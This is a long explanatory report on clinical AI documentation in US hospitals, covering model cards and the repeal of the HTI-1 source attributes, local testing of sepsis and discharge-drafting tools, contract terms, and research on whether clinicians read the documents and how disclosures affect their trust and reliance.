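The last row is calculated from the others. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, and the researchers left out patients who became septic before a reliable score was available. If those patients are counted, a hospital in Michigan that believed it was catching 60% of sepsis would be catching 42%. The size of that loss depends on how quickly a hospital's staff draw blood and its laboratory reports the count, so no vendor can state it on a card.

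The thresholds are just as specific to each site. A committee that copied Emory's threshold of 37 to Michigan would miss many of the patients whom a score of 14 had picked up. The AUC is also little help in choosing between sites. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

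A careful reading of the card could still have helped with the first version. Someone who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs, or a billing label as the outcome, had good reason to distrust the AUC before testing the model on any patients. HTI-1's source attributes did not explicitly include the complete list of inputs or the developer's definition of a case. A hospital that copies the 31 attributes into its contract should add those two.

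Epic reported that by August 2025 the second version was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, which the good results above do not cover.

### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Hospitals usually test an alert silently, which means the tool runs on live patients and stores its scores, but no one on the ward sees them. The scores stay hidden because alerts change what doctors do. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and both orders are part of the standard research definition of sepsis, so the alert would help create the cases that make it look accurate. Wong and colleagues could not avoid this problem entirely, because their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off for a study. They checked that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the hospitals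 moved to the new version, which is a reasonable substitute.

The precision of such a test depends far more on the number of sepsis cases than on the number of patients. If the tool catches 60 of 100 cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 50% to 69%. About 3.3% of patients across the four health systems had sepsis, and at that rate a hospital needs about 3,000 patients to collect 100 cases. A large hospital sees that many in weeks, but a hospital with 20 beds may need years and should join a test with other hospitals or rely on one from a similar hospital.

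A drafting tool is easier to test silently because it can run on the records of patients who have already left. Suppose a hospital wants to check Larkfield's claim that 2% of WardDraft's drafts contain an important error. Two of its doctors read 120 drafts against the records, chosen at random from recent discharges, using Larkfield's definition of an error. Before they start, the committee decides what result would count against the claim:

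- If the true rate is 2%, six or more bad drafts out of 120 would turn up only about 3% of the time.
- If the true rate at this hospital is 6%, six or more would turn up about 73% of the time.

So six errors is a sensible point to stop and ask why. Finding fewer than six doesn't prove the vendor's rate, because a tool with three times that error rate would still pass about one time in four. The committee should also write down what counts as an error before anyone sees a draft, because otherwise a team that likes the tool will tend to dismiss omissions as unimportant.

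The sample should include extra patients from the groups the vendor did not test. Larkfield tested only general medical patients. If a fifth of the hospital's patients are surgical, a random sample will include about 24 of them, too few to support firm conclusions. The committee can review an extra batch of surgical records and report the results separately, or keep the tool off the surgical wards until it has done so.

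### Which hospitals test their tools

The newest national figures on local testing come from Chang and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 edition of a yearly American Hospital Association survey. Hospitals reported what share of their predictive tools someone had evaluated on data from the hospital or its health system. Among hospitals that used such tools, 82% had evaluated at least a few for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after installation. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their tools, but in a year that share rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

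| Hospitals that evaluated all or most of their predictive tools, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the leading record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using other record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

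Independent hospitals' figure for accuracy testing fell from 44% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, while that of hospitals in health systems rose by ten points. Hospitals that build their own models test more than those that buy them. The researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* attribute this to building and testing models requiring much the same skills. The hospitals that most need a vendor's documents are therefore the least able to check them.

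The real figures are probably lower. One person, usually the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and about half of the hospitals did not reply, although the researchers weighted the answers to allow for that. About 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their tools for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. A hospital in a large system could also count a test at a sister hospital, but the results from the four health systems above suggest that this is a weak substitute for a local one. The survey closed in September 2024, three months before vendors had to comply with HTI-1, so the rule cannot have caused the rise in testing.

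Nobody has comparable figures for language models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found from the 2025 survey that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 34% used it to write discharge summaries for patients. Of the hospitals using it for summaries, 67% relied only on their record-software company. Critical access hospitals lagged well behind others in using predictive tools, but were about as likely to use generative ones after adjusting for other differences. Generative tools are therefore spreading quickly into the hospitals that struggled to test simpler predictive ones.

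When hospitals can't test a tool, they take the vendor's word. The California Department of Justice (2026) began an inquiry into bias in hospital software in August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned said they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally had little insight into how the vendor had built its model. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this had reduced bias. The department included these findings in a letter opposing the repeal, so it had a reason to stress them, and it did not say how many hospitals gave each answer.

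The practical course for a small hospital is to use another hospital's test results. It can ask the vendor to name a customer of similar size and patient mix that has tested the tool locally, and ask that customer for the result. It can also test fewer tools, starting with those that affect treatment, and decline any tool it cannot monitor. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) gives this inability to monitor as the reason many rural and safety-net hospitals have not adopted AI.

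### Setting conditions

The local test should lead to written conditions of use, since "approved" alone is rarely enough. For WardDraft, the committee might allow the tool only on general medical wards, require a check of the medication chart before signing, and bar it for stays of more than 30 days because Larkfield never tested those.

The work a sepsis alert creates depends on how the hospital uses it. In the 2026 study, staff who treated each alert as a warning about the next 12 hours would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. Using a score over the whole hospital stay, for example to put a patient on a watch list, cut that to 4 to 8. Wong and colleagues also simulated silencing repeat alerts on the same patient for eight hours. This removed a large share of the alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false, so the researchers recommend adding a step such as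 a bedside check by a nurse. A committee could reasonably approve the model for a watch list but not for paging staff.

### What to put in the contract

Once the repeal takes effect, a hospital can count on getting the source attributes only if its contract requires them. The attributes alone would leave out much of what the committee needs, so the contract should cover more:

| Subject | What the vendor agrees to |
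|---|---|
| The document | Supply the 31 attributes, the full list of inputs, the definition of a case or an error, and the name and release of any base model |
| Its accuracy | Accept the document as part of the contract, so that a false entry is a breach, and correct mistakes within a set number of days |
| Changes | Give notice before changing the base model, the prompt or the threshold, with test results from before and after |
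| Monitoring data | Log each output with the version that produced it, share the vendor's own monitoring results, and report serious errors found at other hospitals |
| Testing | Let the hospital run its own records through the tool at any time, read the prompt in confidence and publish what it finds |
| Stopping | Let the hospital switch the tool off without penalty if errors pass an agreed limit, and keep the logs |
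| Liability | State who pays if a fault in the tool harms a patient |

If Larkfield uses 30 of the 60 days' notice it gets from OpenAI to choose and test a replacement, it can give its customers at most 30 days' notice. Reading 120 drafts takes two doctors a total of about 80 hours, so each would have to find ten hours a week for four weeks. A hospital that can't spare that time should ask for the right to pause the tool during a change. A vendor whose supplier gives no notice cannot honestly promise any, so the committee should check this before signing.

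The logs need a version number beside each draft so that an investigator can tell which model wrote it. The contract should also include a duty to report problems, as Medicare's prior authorisation pilot shows. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months, for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, and the public learned of this only through a records lawsuit. A hospital rarely hears about another hospital's trouble with the same product unless a contract requires someone to report it.

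Liability is the hardest term to settle. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on HHS RFI to Increase AI Adoption* (2026) reports that participants at a round table on clinical AI said responsibility and indemnity remain unresolved for tools that are not medical devices. Vendors will usually blame the doctor who signed. The hospital's best reply is to cite the card. If Larkfield wrote that WardDraft warns the doctor when it drops old notes, and it gave no warning, the doctor's signature doesn't excuse the false entry.

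A small hospital has little power to insist on most of this. It should use what power it has to get notice of changes to the tool and the right to stop using it, because these give it some protection even when the rest of the document is poor.

### Watching the tool and starting again

After installation, the committee repeats a smaller version of the local test and compares the two results. If the tool issues alerts, the committee should track how many patients it flags each week, how many of them have the condition, and how many cases it misses. Missed cases take the most effort to count because someone has to look for them among the patients the tool did not flag. The committee should also log which alerts staff override.

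An update does not always call for the full procedure:

- A new base model, or a sepsis model retrained on new data, calls for a complete local test and a fresh look at the conditions.
- A changed prompt or threshold calls for a rerun of the saved test records, with doctors reading the drafts that differ.
- A changed screen calls for a check that warnings still appear where the card places them.

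The hospital should also save its original test records so that it can run the same cases through each version of the model. It needs to replace some from time to time, since a vendor that has seen the errors may fix only those cases.

Changes at the hospital matter as much as changes by the vendor. If the emergency department starts drawing blood later, more patients will pass their first hour without a usable sepsis score. If doctors begin dictating shorter notes, WardDraft will have less to summarise. The vendor's version number stays the same in both cases, so the committee should list the local changes that would trigger a new test.

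### What hospitals asked the health department for in 2026

Hospitals did not want to do all of this checking alone. In February 2026 they had two chances to tell HHS so, by responding to its proposal to repeal the model card requirement and to a separate request for ideas on speeding up clinical AI.

The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, asked ONC not to repeal the requirement. Its members had told it that the attributes were among the few transparency standards that helped them choose and install AI tools. The association supported much of the rest of the rule, including its overall aim of cutting costs for vendors, so it was not objecting to deregulation in general.

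In its answer to the other request, the American Hospital Association asked for standards that vendors would have to meet after a sale, with set performance measures, thresholds and a duty to tell users how a product is doing. It also asked for:

- a voluntary certification of vendors, to give hospitals some basic assurance before they buy
- guidance on documentation, monitoring and incident reporting for tools that are not devices
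- payment that covers the time clinicians spend checking AI output

The association represents hospitals and prefers that duties fall on others. In the same letter, it opposed mandatory cybersecurity rules for hospitals. But its argument about post-sale standards is sound, because only the vendor can see how a product performs across all its customers.

At a public webinar in June, HHS summarised the answers it had received. Respondents of all kinds wanted coordination between agencies, help with installing and governing tools, and better ways to evaluate them, according to the transcript, *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). Arman Sharma, an HHS official, said people look to the government for a signal of which products are good, and that there was demand to "begin to quantify what exactly good means". Four months later ONC finalised the repeal. A federal benchmark, if one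 follows, could show which drafting tools are weak everywhere, but a hospital in Michigan could not use it, or Epic's AUC, to work out that its threshold should be 14.

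## Whether clinicians open and read the documents

When ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, vendors had been supplying source attributes for almost a year. ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one. It concluded that it had been wrong in HTI-1 to assume that hospitals and health professionals would value the information when deciding whether to install or use a tool. If ONC is right, much of the effort that goes into writing and updating model cards is wasted, but there is little evidence for or against its conclusion.

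### What ONC's statement rests on

ONC cited a letter of 16 April 2025 in which the EHR Association, a vendor group, reported that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes during care. Its members had by then been required to supply the attributes for 15 weeks, and the association wanted the requirement to end.

The vendors may still be right that doctors on the ward lack time to read the documents. But that is a reason doctors might not read them, not a measure of how many did. Vendors could have supplied that figure more easily than anyone else, since the attributes are in their software. Their complaint also covered only clinical users during care, whereas ONC's sentence covers administrators, who can read a model card when no patient is waiting.

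ONC examined the use of another function more closely in the same proposal. Before proposing to drop that function, which filters the results of quality measures, it held listening sessions with providers, read correspondence and counted the certified products that offered the function (71, compared with 340 that offered related functions). The product count doesn't measure how many people use the filter, but ONC cited nothing comparable on source attributes.

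The words "publicly available" also matter, because most evidence that clinicians read the documents would be in private systems. Certified software has to log who views or changes patients' data, but a model card contains no patient data, so a vendor could comply without logging who opened one. The certification programme also requires vendors to report how much customers use certain functions. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) mentions such measures for access, data exchange and immunisation, but none for source attributes.

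A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if evidence would have turned up had the claim been true. Here it probably would not have, because no rule required hospitals to publish usage data, and researchers who began counting in January 2025 would have struggled to publish by December. ONC's statement would therefore probably have been true whether 5% or 95% of the intended readers had opened the attributes.

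AMIA asked ONC what literature review, evaluation methods and monitoring it had used to reach its conclusion. It also argued that less than a year of experience was too little to judge the requirement, but that would also be too little for AMIA to show that the attributes worked.

ONC's position seems to have shifted by October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the repeal in its final rule by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. This claim is narrower than the earlier statement because it leaves out administrators, but stronger because "rarely" implies that somebody observed what clinicians did. Nonalgorithmic criticizes the repeal but accepts the claim, and gives no figure for it. Section III.A.2.e of the final rule, which deals with decision support, is the place to look for a figure before repeating the claim.

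### What a count would have to measure

A hospital can count how often staff open a model card, but the count depends on who has access and where the link is. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) describes how HTI-1 handled access and presentation. ONC first suggested that users should at least be able to see the attributes on the screen or through a link, but dropped that wording after commenters warned that too much information on the screen could make software harder to use. The final rule let vendors decide how to present the attributes and guaranteed access only to a few identified users. A vendor could therefore have complied with a page several menus deep that most doctors had no permission to open.

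If a hospital with 2,000 staff gave access to the ten members of its governance committee, and all ten read every entry, a log would show that 0.5% of the staff had opened the attributes, although every intended reader had.

Usage rates also depend on how often doctors need to open the document. A doctor might read a sepsis model's card once, when the hospital installs the model, and then rely on memory. If 200 doctors each do that and together receive 20,000 alerts over the year, the log will show openings for only 1% of alerts, even though every doctor has read the card.

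| What to count | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with access who have opened the card at least once | Whether it has reached its intended readers | Some will open it by accident or close it at once |
| Openings in the month after an update | Whether readers notice changes | Few will look if nobody announces the update |
| Entries that the hospital has added or edited | Whether anyone works with the document | A hospital that has run no local test has little to add |
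| Share of users who can answer a question about the tool's limits | Whether the information has arrived by any route | Some will guess correctly |

The last count is the most useful for clinicians, because a doctor can learn what a card contains without opening it. AMIA notes that health systems can use the information to guide and teach their staff. If a committee reads in a card that a drafting tool ignores the medication chart, and a trainer tells every new doctor this, the card has served its purpose even if no doctor has seen it.

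### What clinicians say they want

Evidence that clinicians want documentation is easier to find than evidence that they use it. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey that compared physicians' views in 2023 and 2024. Of the physicians surveyed, 78% rated information about how an AI tool's performance is monitored as useful, and the same share wanted clear explanations and references for its decisions. Another 72% rated performance and validation data as useful, and 70% said the same of examples of use with expected outputs.

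The AMA is a professional body, not a vendor, but respondents can easily call information useful whether or not they would read it. Few respondents can have used a source attribute, since vendors had until the end of 2024 to supply these attributes. The figures are better evidence of what to put in a card than of whether anyone will read it. Monitoring, for instance, is at the top of the list and is among the subjects that fifteen health systems found missing from CHAI's cards.

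For the Dutch study by Mingels and colleagues, one researcher interviewed the eight clinicians and eight AI experts for 30 to 60 minutes each between August and November 2024. All the clinicians worked in university hospitals or a specialist institute, in internal medicine, oncology, gastroenterology, cardiology or radiology, and all had come across AI tools at work. The model card, Model Facts label and TRIPOD report they saw all described the same model.

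| Subject | Clinicians | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the patients came from, how many there were and whom the developer left out | Much the same, with emphasis on how evenly the data covered different kinds of patient |
| Performance | Sensitivity and specificity at the relevant threshold, and when a result is good enough to act on | A range of uncertainty, to show when a patient is an unusual case |
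| Limits of use | Specific warnings, but divided over pop-ups and blocks | Software that refuses inputs or predictions outside the tool's scope |
| Presentation | Plain statistical terms they learned in training, such as false positives | Agreed that technical language was a barrier |

The clinicians wanted some specific information. One asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients with limited spread to the lymph nodes would suit a patient with more. Another wanted to know about exclusions such as pregnancy or a high body mass index, because doctors overlook them in daily practice. A third said that even a model with an AUC of 0.88 would be poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity was wrong for the question at hand. Clinicians could often work out what a performance figure meant but not whether it was good. A card can help by giving the figure for current practice next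 to it.

The two groups disagreed most over enforcement. AI experts thought it safest to build the limits into the software, so that a tool for patients under 70, for example, would reject anyone older. Some clinicians objected that this was for them to judge. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 70 or 80, while some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. This objection is fair if the developer chose the age limit for convenience, but much weaker if the model was trained on no patients of that kind, because knowing the patient does not help a doctor predict what the model will do. A card that gives the reason for each limit would let a doctor tell which case applies.

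Experts also admitted that limitations sections are often vague, partly because developers lack the clinical background to know which failures matter. They recommended writing those sections with clinicians and testing a prototype to find likely misuses.

None of the three formats satisfied everyone. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label best, but the label left out the size of the training data, the exclusions and the balance between groups. The TRIPOD report included these and was familiar because it resembled a journal paper, though some clinicians said they might as well read the paper. They also found its section on the balance of the data overwhelming. Mingels and colleagues cite an earlier study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the label's performance table.

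These preferences are a weak basis for choosing a format. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, and the researchers deliberately varied the style, using bullet points in one, prose in another and a table in another. A participant who preferred the label may have preferred its layout, length or contents. Choosing between documents in an interview is also very different from opening one between patients.

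The interviews are better evidence of whether doctors would read the documents at all. Of the 18 invited clinicians who did not take part, eight said they had no time. Those who took part often said AI intrigued them, but many said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read up on a model. They expected doctors to skip or forget disclaimers, and one said that people would not look at references much either. Other doctors are unlikely to read more than these volunteers would. The interviews are the best support for the vendors' claim about the bedside, and the clinicians had no stake in the repeal.

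### Users who assume that someone else has checked

The European interviews by Goerss and colleagues suggest another reason clinicians don't read the documents. The CAIDX project held them between November 2023 and April 2024. The findings are mostly German because the formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, but partners in Denmark, Sweden and Poland then compared the results with their own interviews.

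One radiologist told the interviewers of having no time to check the tools in use, assumed that "every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked", and did not think it was a doctor's job to question the validity of certified tools. This is one person's view, but Goerss and colleagues write that many physicians seem to assume that the hospital or the manufacturer has dealt with the question of validity, and they call the result a dangerous gap in responsibility.

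The radiologist sees no reason to look at the documents, so a better layout, plainer language or a more prominent link would not change this habit. The attitude is not unreasonable, since doctors do not read a scanner's engineering file before using it either. It is safe as long as somebody else has checked the tool, but many drafting tools have not been checked by any regulator.

Other users wanted information only in some cases. A urologist suggested a "More Information" button for when the technology has not answered the question or the result seems doubtful. In general, the clinicians did not want to learn how a model works, but they wanted enough information to feel secure when a result was uncertain. A card that doctors open only in doubtful cases could be worth having even if they rarely open it.

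From the interviews, the project drew up eight questions that potential users put to vendors:

- What is the purpose of the tool?
- What does it add to the current best method?
- How good is the algorithm?
- What data went into it?
- How did the developer validate it?
- Which features did the model rely on for a particular prediction?
- What are its limitations?
- How could someone misuse it?

Any good model card covers most of these questions, but cards commonly report a model's performance without comparing it with the existing method, so a doctor cannot tell what the tool adds. Because a card is written in advance, only the software can explain a prediction for a particular patient, for example by marking the area of a scan that influenced the result.

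IT staff in the same interviews asked instead for information about how data flow through the tool and which interfaces it needs. Developers who test a card only on doctors will not learn whether it works for IT staff.

### Whether committees read them

Many opponents of the repeal accept that few doctors read model cards at the bedside but argue that doctors were never the main readers. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) makes this case most directly, arguing that the source attributes served procurement officers, compliance leads and quality committees, who needed a common minimum of information to compare vendors and audit installed tools. AMIA likewise wrote that transparency generally supports evaluation by a health system's governance process rather than decisions at the point of care.

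The history only partly supports this. The limited access that HTI-1 guaranteed suits a committee, but ONC's summary of what the rule had assumed mentioned both health care organisations and health care professionals, and both installing a tool and using it. ONC had also hoped that clinicians would read the documents at the bedside, so it had reason to be disappointed that they didn't.

The reply also needs evidence of its own, because ONC's statement covered administrators. What exists is testimony:

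- AMIA says that health systems request and review model cards from current and prospective vendors when considering AI tools. It gives no figures, and its members include people who do this work.
- WEDI (2026), an advisory body on health data whose members include insurers, providers and software vendors, held a session for members on 3 February 2026. It reports hearing that physicians had found the information valuable in decisions about buying, installing and using AI.
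- The American Hospital Association cited similar reports from its members when it asked ONC to keep the requirement.
- *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook on AI governance at academic medical centres, makes the source attributes a required item when a clinical AI tool enters review. It also claims that HTI-1 led several major centres to adopt model cards for their own tools, but the passage names none of them.

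WEDI's account is the most persuasive of these, although it comes from a meeting and has no numbers. WEDI supported the general direction of ONC's proposal, and vendors took part in the session, so it had little reason to defend this requirement. Its summary does not make clear how many physicians attended or whether other members spoke for them. The handbook is the least persuasive. It overstates HTI-1 by claiming that hospitals had to document the tools they built themselves, and its checklist shows only that someone must attach the attributes to an application, which a committee could file without reading.

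Some evidence points the other way. Goerss and colleagues found that people directly involved in buying AI tools often described the process as opaque and hard to reconstruct. A purchase often depended on one motivated physician, who lacked the time or the procedural knowledge to manage it. In such a hospital, nobody may be assigned to read the document. The Californian hospitals that relied on vendors' assurances about bias are weaker evidence, because the inquiry they were answering began before HTI-1 gave them another source of information.

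Judging by the testimony as a whole, some committees probably ask for the documents, and committees are more likely than ward doctors to read them. The testimony does not show how many committees read them, or how closely. Hospitals could fill this gap with little extra work, because a committee that works through a card already produces questions to the vendor, minutes and conditions of use. If ten hospitals published how many tools they had reviewed and how many questions each card had prompted, that would be more evidence than either side had during the rulemaking.

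AMIA recommends a public collection of cards to make comparison easier. The collection would also help measure interest, because its operator could publish how many views each card gets, although visits from competitors and automated programs would inflate the count.

Access to the documents may make clinicians trust an AI tool more. AMIA reports that its physician members would distrust advice from an AI tool if they had no opportunity to see how its developer had trained it, even if they did not always look. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, also cited trust when he opposed the repeal, Healthcare Dive reported. If they are right, the documents have some value even if no clinician opens them, and how often clinicians open them is the wrong test. But a vendor could gain the same trust by publishing a bad model card that nobody opened, so the benefit is real only if somebody qualified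 has read the contents.

### Formats and moments of delivery

Users in both interview studies preferred a short summary first, with more detail on request. Mingels and colleagues point out that patient decision aids and web pages such as Wikipedia already work this way. Participants in their study wanted the information available inside the clinical software whenever they were using the tool. They also suggested interactive charts showing where a patient falls within the training population, which would answer their main question without their having to read a table.

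The first layer is hard to keep short once other readers add their requirements. The Dutch participants most liked Duke's original label, which did not have the fields that DIHI later added for HTI-1. The longer version will be more useful to a committee but probably less useful to a doctor, unless the software shows only the first page and links to the rest.

Participants proposed several moments for delivering the information:

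- **When the hospital introduces the tool.** Suggestions included presentations, workshops, e-learning and practice sessions. One clinician thought that doctors would remember more if they could use the model on the day of the presentation.
- **When a result looks doubtful.** The urologist's button would serve here, and it costs a busy user nothing in ordinary cases.
- **When someone uses the tool outside its scope.** A pop-up reaches people who would never open a card, but clinicians warned that colleagues tired of alerts would ignore it.

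Training may not reach everyone either. The head of IT at one hospital told Goerss and colleagues that physicians in particular do not take up the training needed to adapt speech recognition to their own voice. An on-screen warning reaches a doctor who missed the workshop, so the few facts that affect safety should appear there even if the hospital also teaches them.

Neither interview study measured whether any of these formats increases use. Both collected opinions, and Mingels and colleagues leave the effect of information on adoption to future research. HTI-1 let each vendor choose how to display the same attributes, so until the repeal takes effect, hospitals with different record systems can still compare how often staff open them.

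A hospital introducing a drafting tool such as WardDraft could also run its own test. It would give a random half of its doctors a link to the full card and show the other half the one-screen summary beside each draft. A month later, it would ask all of them whether the tool reads the medication chart. Comparing their answers would be fairer than counting clicks, because the summary needs none. With about 95 doctors in each group, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% correct, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, to 70%. Doctors on the same ward will talk to each other, which would shrink the difference between the groups, so a hospital with enough wards should assign whole wards instead and recruit more doctors.

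## Whether the documents change clinicians' trust and decisions

A model card helps in patient care only if it improves how clinicians use the model's output. A doctor can read the whole card and still follow the model exactly as before. Few experiments have tested whether cards improve clinicians' decisions, and the largest found almost no effect. Many more have tested explanations of single answers, which give clinicians a different kind of information.

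### Trust and reliance

Trust in a model is an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define reliance as the extent to which a model influences a person, and they measure it by how far someone moves towards the model's answer. A sonographer who estimates a pregnancy at 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and changes theirs to 210 has moved halfway. Trust makes such a move more likely but doesn't determine it, since a tired doctor may accept the output of a tool they distrust.

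A good card should help clinicians rely on a model appropriately, not simply trust it more. Nicolson and colleagues define appropriate reliance as following the model when it is more accurate than the person, and not when it is less accurate. A doctor who gets 70 cases in 100 right alone would get ten more right by copying a model that gets 80 right, and ten fewer by copying one that gets 60 right. The card should raise this doctor's reliance on the better model and lower it on the worse one. Ideally, it would also help the doctor recognise the cases where the better model fails.

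*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, reports that individual clinicians often could not tell a correct AI recommendation from an incorrect one unaided. Clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, and their performance fell substantially when the recommendations were wrong. More experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less, which is reasonable, since they have less to gain from it.

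Early experience with a tool can also mislead clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A card giving the true error rate would have contradicted the impression left by the first ten cases, but it might not have changed the ratings.

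### Experiments that told clinicians about the model

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a model card. It surveyed 420 American physicians in family and internal medicine about a tool called MedAssist and a 33-year-old patient who might need either an antidepressant or a referral for attention deficit disorder. Some physicians read five sentences on how the hospital used MedAssist, how to operate it and which records it drew on. Others read ten sentences, which added where the developers had built and trained it, what data they had used and its AUC. MedAssist then either recommended treatment or did not.

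The longer description made little difference. It raised agreement with the statement "I am confident in this decision" by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, which was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes (adjusted p = 0.072). Its effects on whether physicians thought MedAssist had improved their confidence or the patient's care were close to zero. The two groups did not differ detectably in their trust in the tool, their willingness to use it or their decision to prescribe or refer. Physicians who already knew AI well or had used it rated MedAssist's contribution higher, but that experience was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause.

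This is decent evidence that a few extra sentences of background do not affect physicians much on average, but weaker evidence against model cards. Every physician with the longer text read the same facts, so the study could not show whether people respond differently to good and bad news about a model. The only performance figure was the AUC, which is of little use at the bedside. The cases also had no correct answers, so they could not reveal whether physicians relied on the model appropriately. Only about 4% of the 10,000 physicians sampled took part, and they answered between May 2023 and January 2024, before most doctors had much experience with language models.

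Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested a more specific disclosure. They told physicians whether a model had learned from patients like the one in front of them, which is what most of the Dutch clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted to know. The 32 physicians, nearly all of them still in training, worked through 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and chose between two treatments labelled red and blue. Each case proceeded in steps:

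1. The physicians saw the results of a simulated randomised trial, which always favoured red.
2. They saw a simulated model's predictions for this particular patient.
3. They learned whether the model's training data included similar patients, and how the model had performed on outside data.

At each step they chose a treatment and rated their confidence out of ten.

Many physicians followed the model before they knew anything about its quality. In one case the trial applied to the patient but the model predicted no benefit from the red treatment, and 21 of the 32 physicians switched to blue at the second step. When the model also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 switched. The disclosure at the third step then moved their confidence in the right direction, raising it when the model had been trained on similar patients and lowering it when it had not.

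The disclosure changed physicians' choices less than their confidence. In a case where the patient had kidney disease, 23 physicians had switched to blue because of the model. After learning that the model had seen no similar patients, only 3 of the 32 changed their choice. In another case with the same disclosure, 9 did. Staying with blue was not clearly a mistake, because these patients would not have qualified for the trial either, so the physicians had no better evidence to use. They had also made their choices before reading the disclosure. Hussain and colleagues suggest that software might instead require clinicians to review a model's quality before seeing its prediction, but they did not test this.

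Some physicians found the warning reassuring. In interviews afterwards, one called it "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance" and said that the tool's honesty gave them more confidence. The statement "few patients with kidney disease in the training data" may therefore reassure some readers, and is easier to misread than the instruction "Do not use for patients with kidney disease".

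In three cases, the physicians also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's result on the records of comparable patients. Their confidence rose when the model passed this check and fell when it failed, yet 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the check when asked. If clinicians respond mainly to whether a model passes, a weak test with an impressive name could raise their confidence as much as a strong one. This is a good reason for someone on the governance committee to read the methods.

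Training can also deliver this information. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues gave 20 Dutch radiologists a tutorial, illustrated with three scans, on what an AI tool for finding lung nodules could do and where it typically failed. The radiologists' average score on questions about the tool's abilities and limits rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11, but their trust did not change significantly. Their understanding did not improve further as they read seven scans with the tool, so a hospital cannot assume staff will learn a tool's limits by using it.

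The tutorial study had no comparison group without a tutorial, so nobody can tell whether the tutorial affected decisions or how much of the gain came from answering the same questions twice. Several of the researchers worked for Philips, which sells imaging equipment. The radiologists used the tool sensibly, changing their follow-up advice in 12 of 140 assessments. Seven of these changes corrected wrong advice, and one made correct advice wrong.

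Evidence is scarce partly because researchers often withhold this information on purpose. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on decision support for medical emergencies, the simulated system was right 75% of the time. The researchers told participants that it could make mistakes but, to avoid biasing them, did not disclose its accuracy or how it was developed. That was a sound choice for a study of recommendations, but it left out the information a card would supply.

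Experiments outside medicine are a weak substitute for studies of clinicians. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that studies of reliance draw heavily on lay users and crowd workers, who may put in little effort and may not represent people who do complex tasks for a living. These studies can suggest how people in general react to an accuracy figure, but nurses and radiologists may react differently because they have expertise, legal responsibility and patients waiting.

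### What explanations of single answers can tell us

Most of the remaining evidence concerns explainable AI, software that shows why a model gave a particular answer, for example by highlighting the part of an X-ray that influenced it. Yoo and colleagues distinguish trust in a system, which determines whether people adopt it and keep using it, from trust in one of its recommendations. Documentation is mainly relevant to trust in the system, and explanations to trust in the recommendation. Clinicians see an explanation with every answer but may read a card only once. A card can contain facts that clinicians can't learn from a single case, such as how often the model errs in patients over 80.

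Findings about explanations therefore apply only partly to model cards. They do bear on one assumption behind the cards, that clinicians with more information will better judge when to follow a model.

The best-known test of that assumption is a randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. As Miliard describes in *JAMA research*, clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

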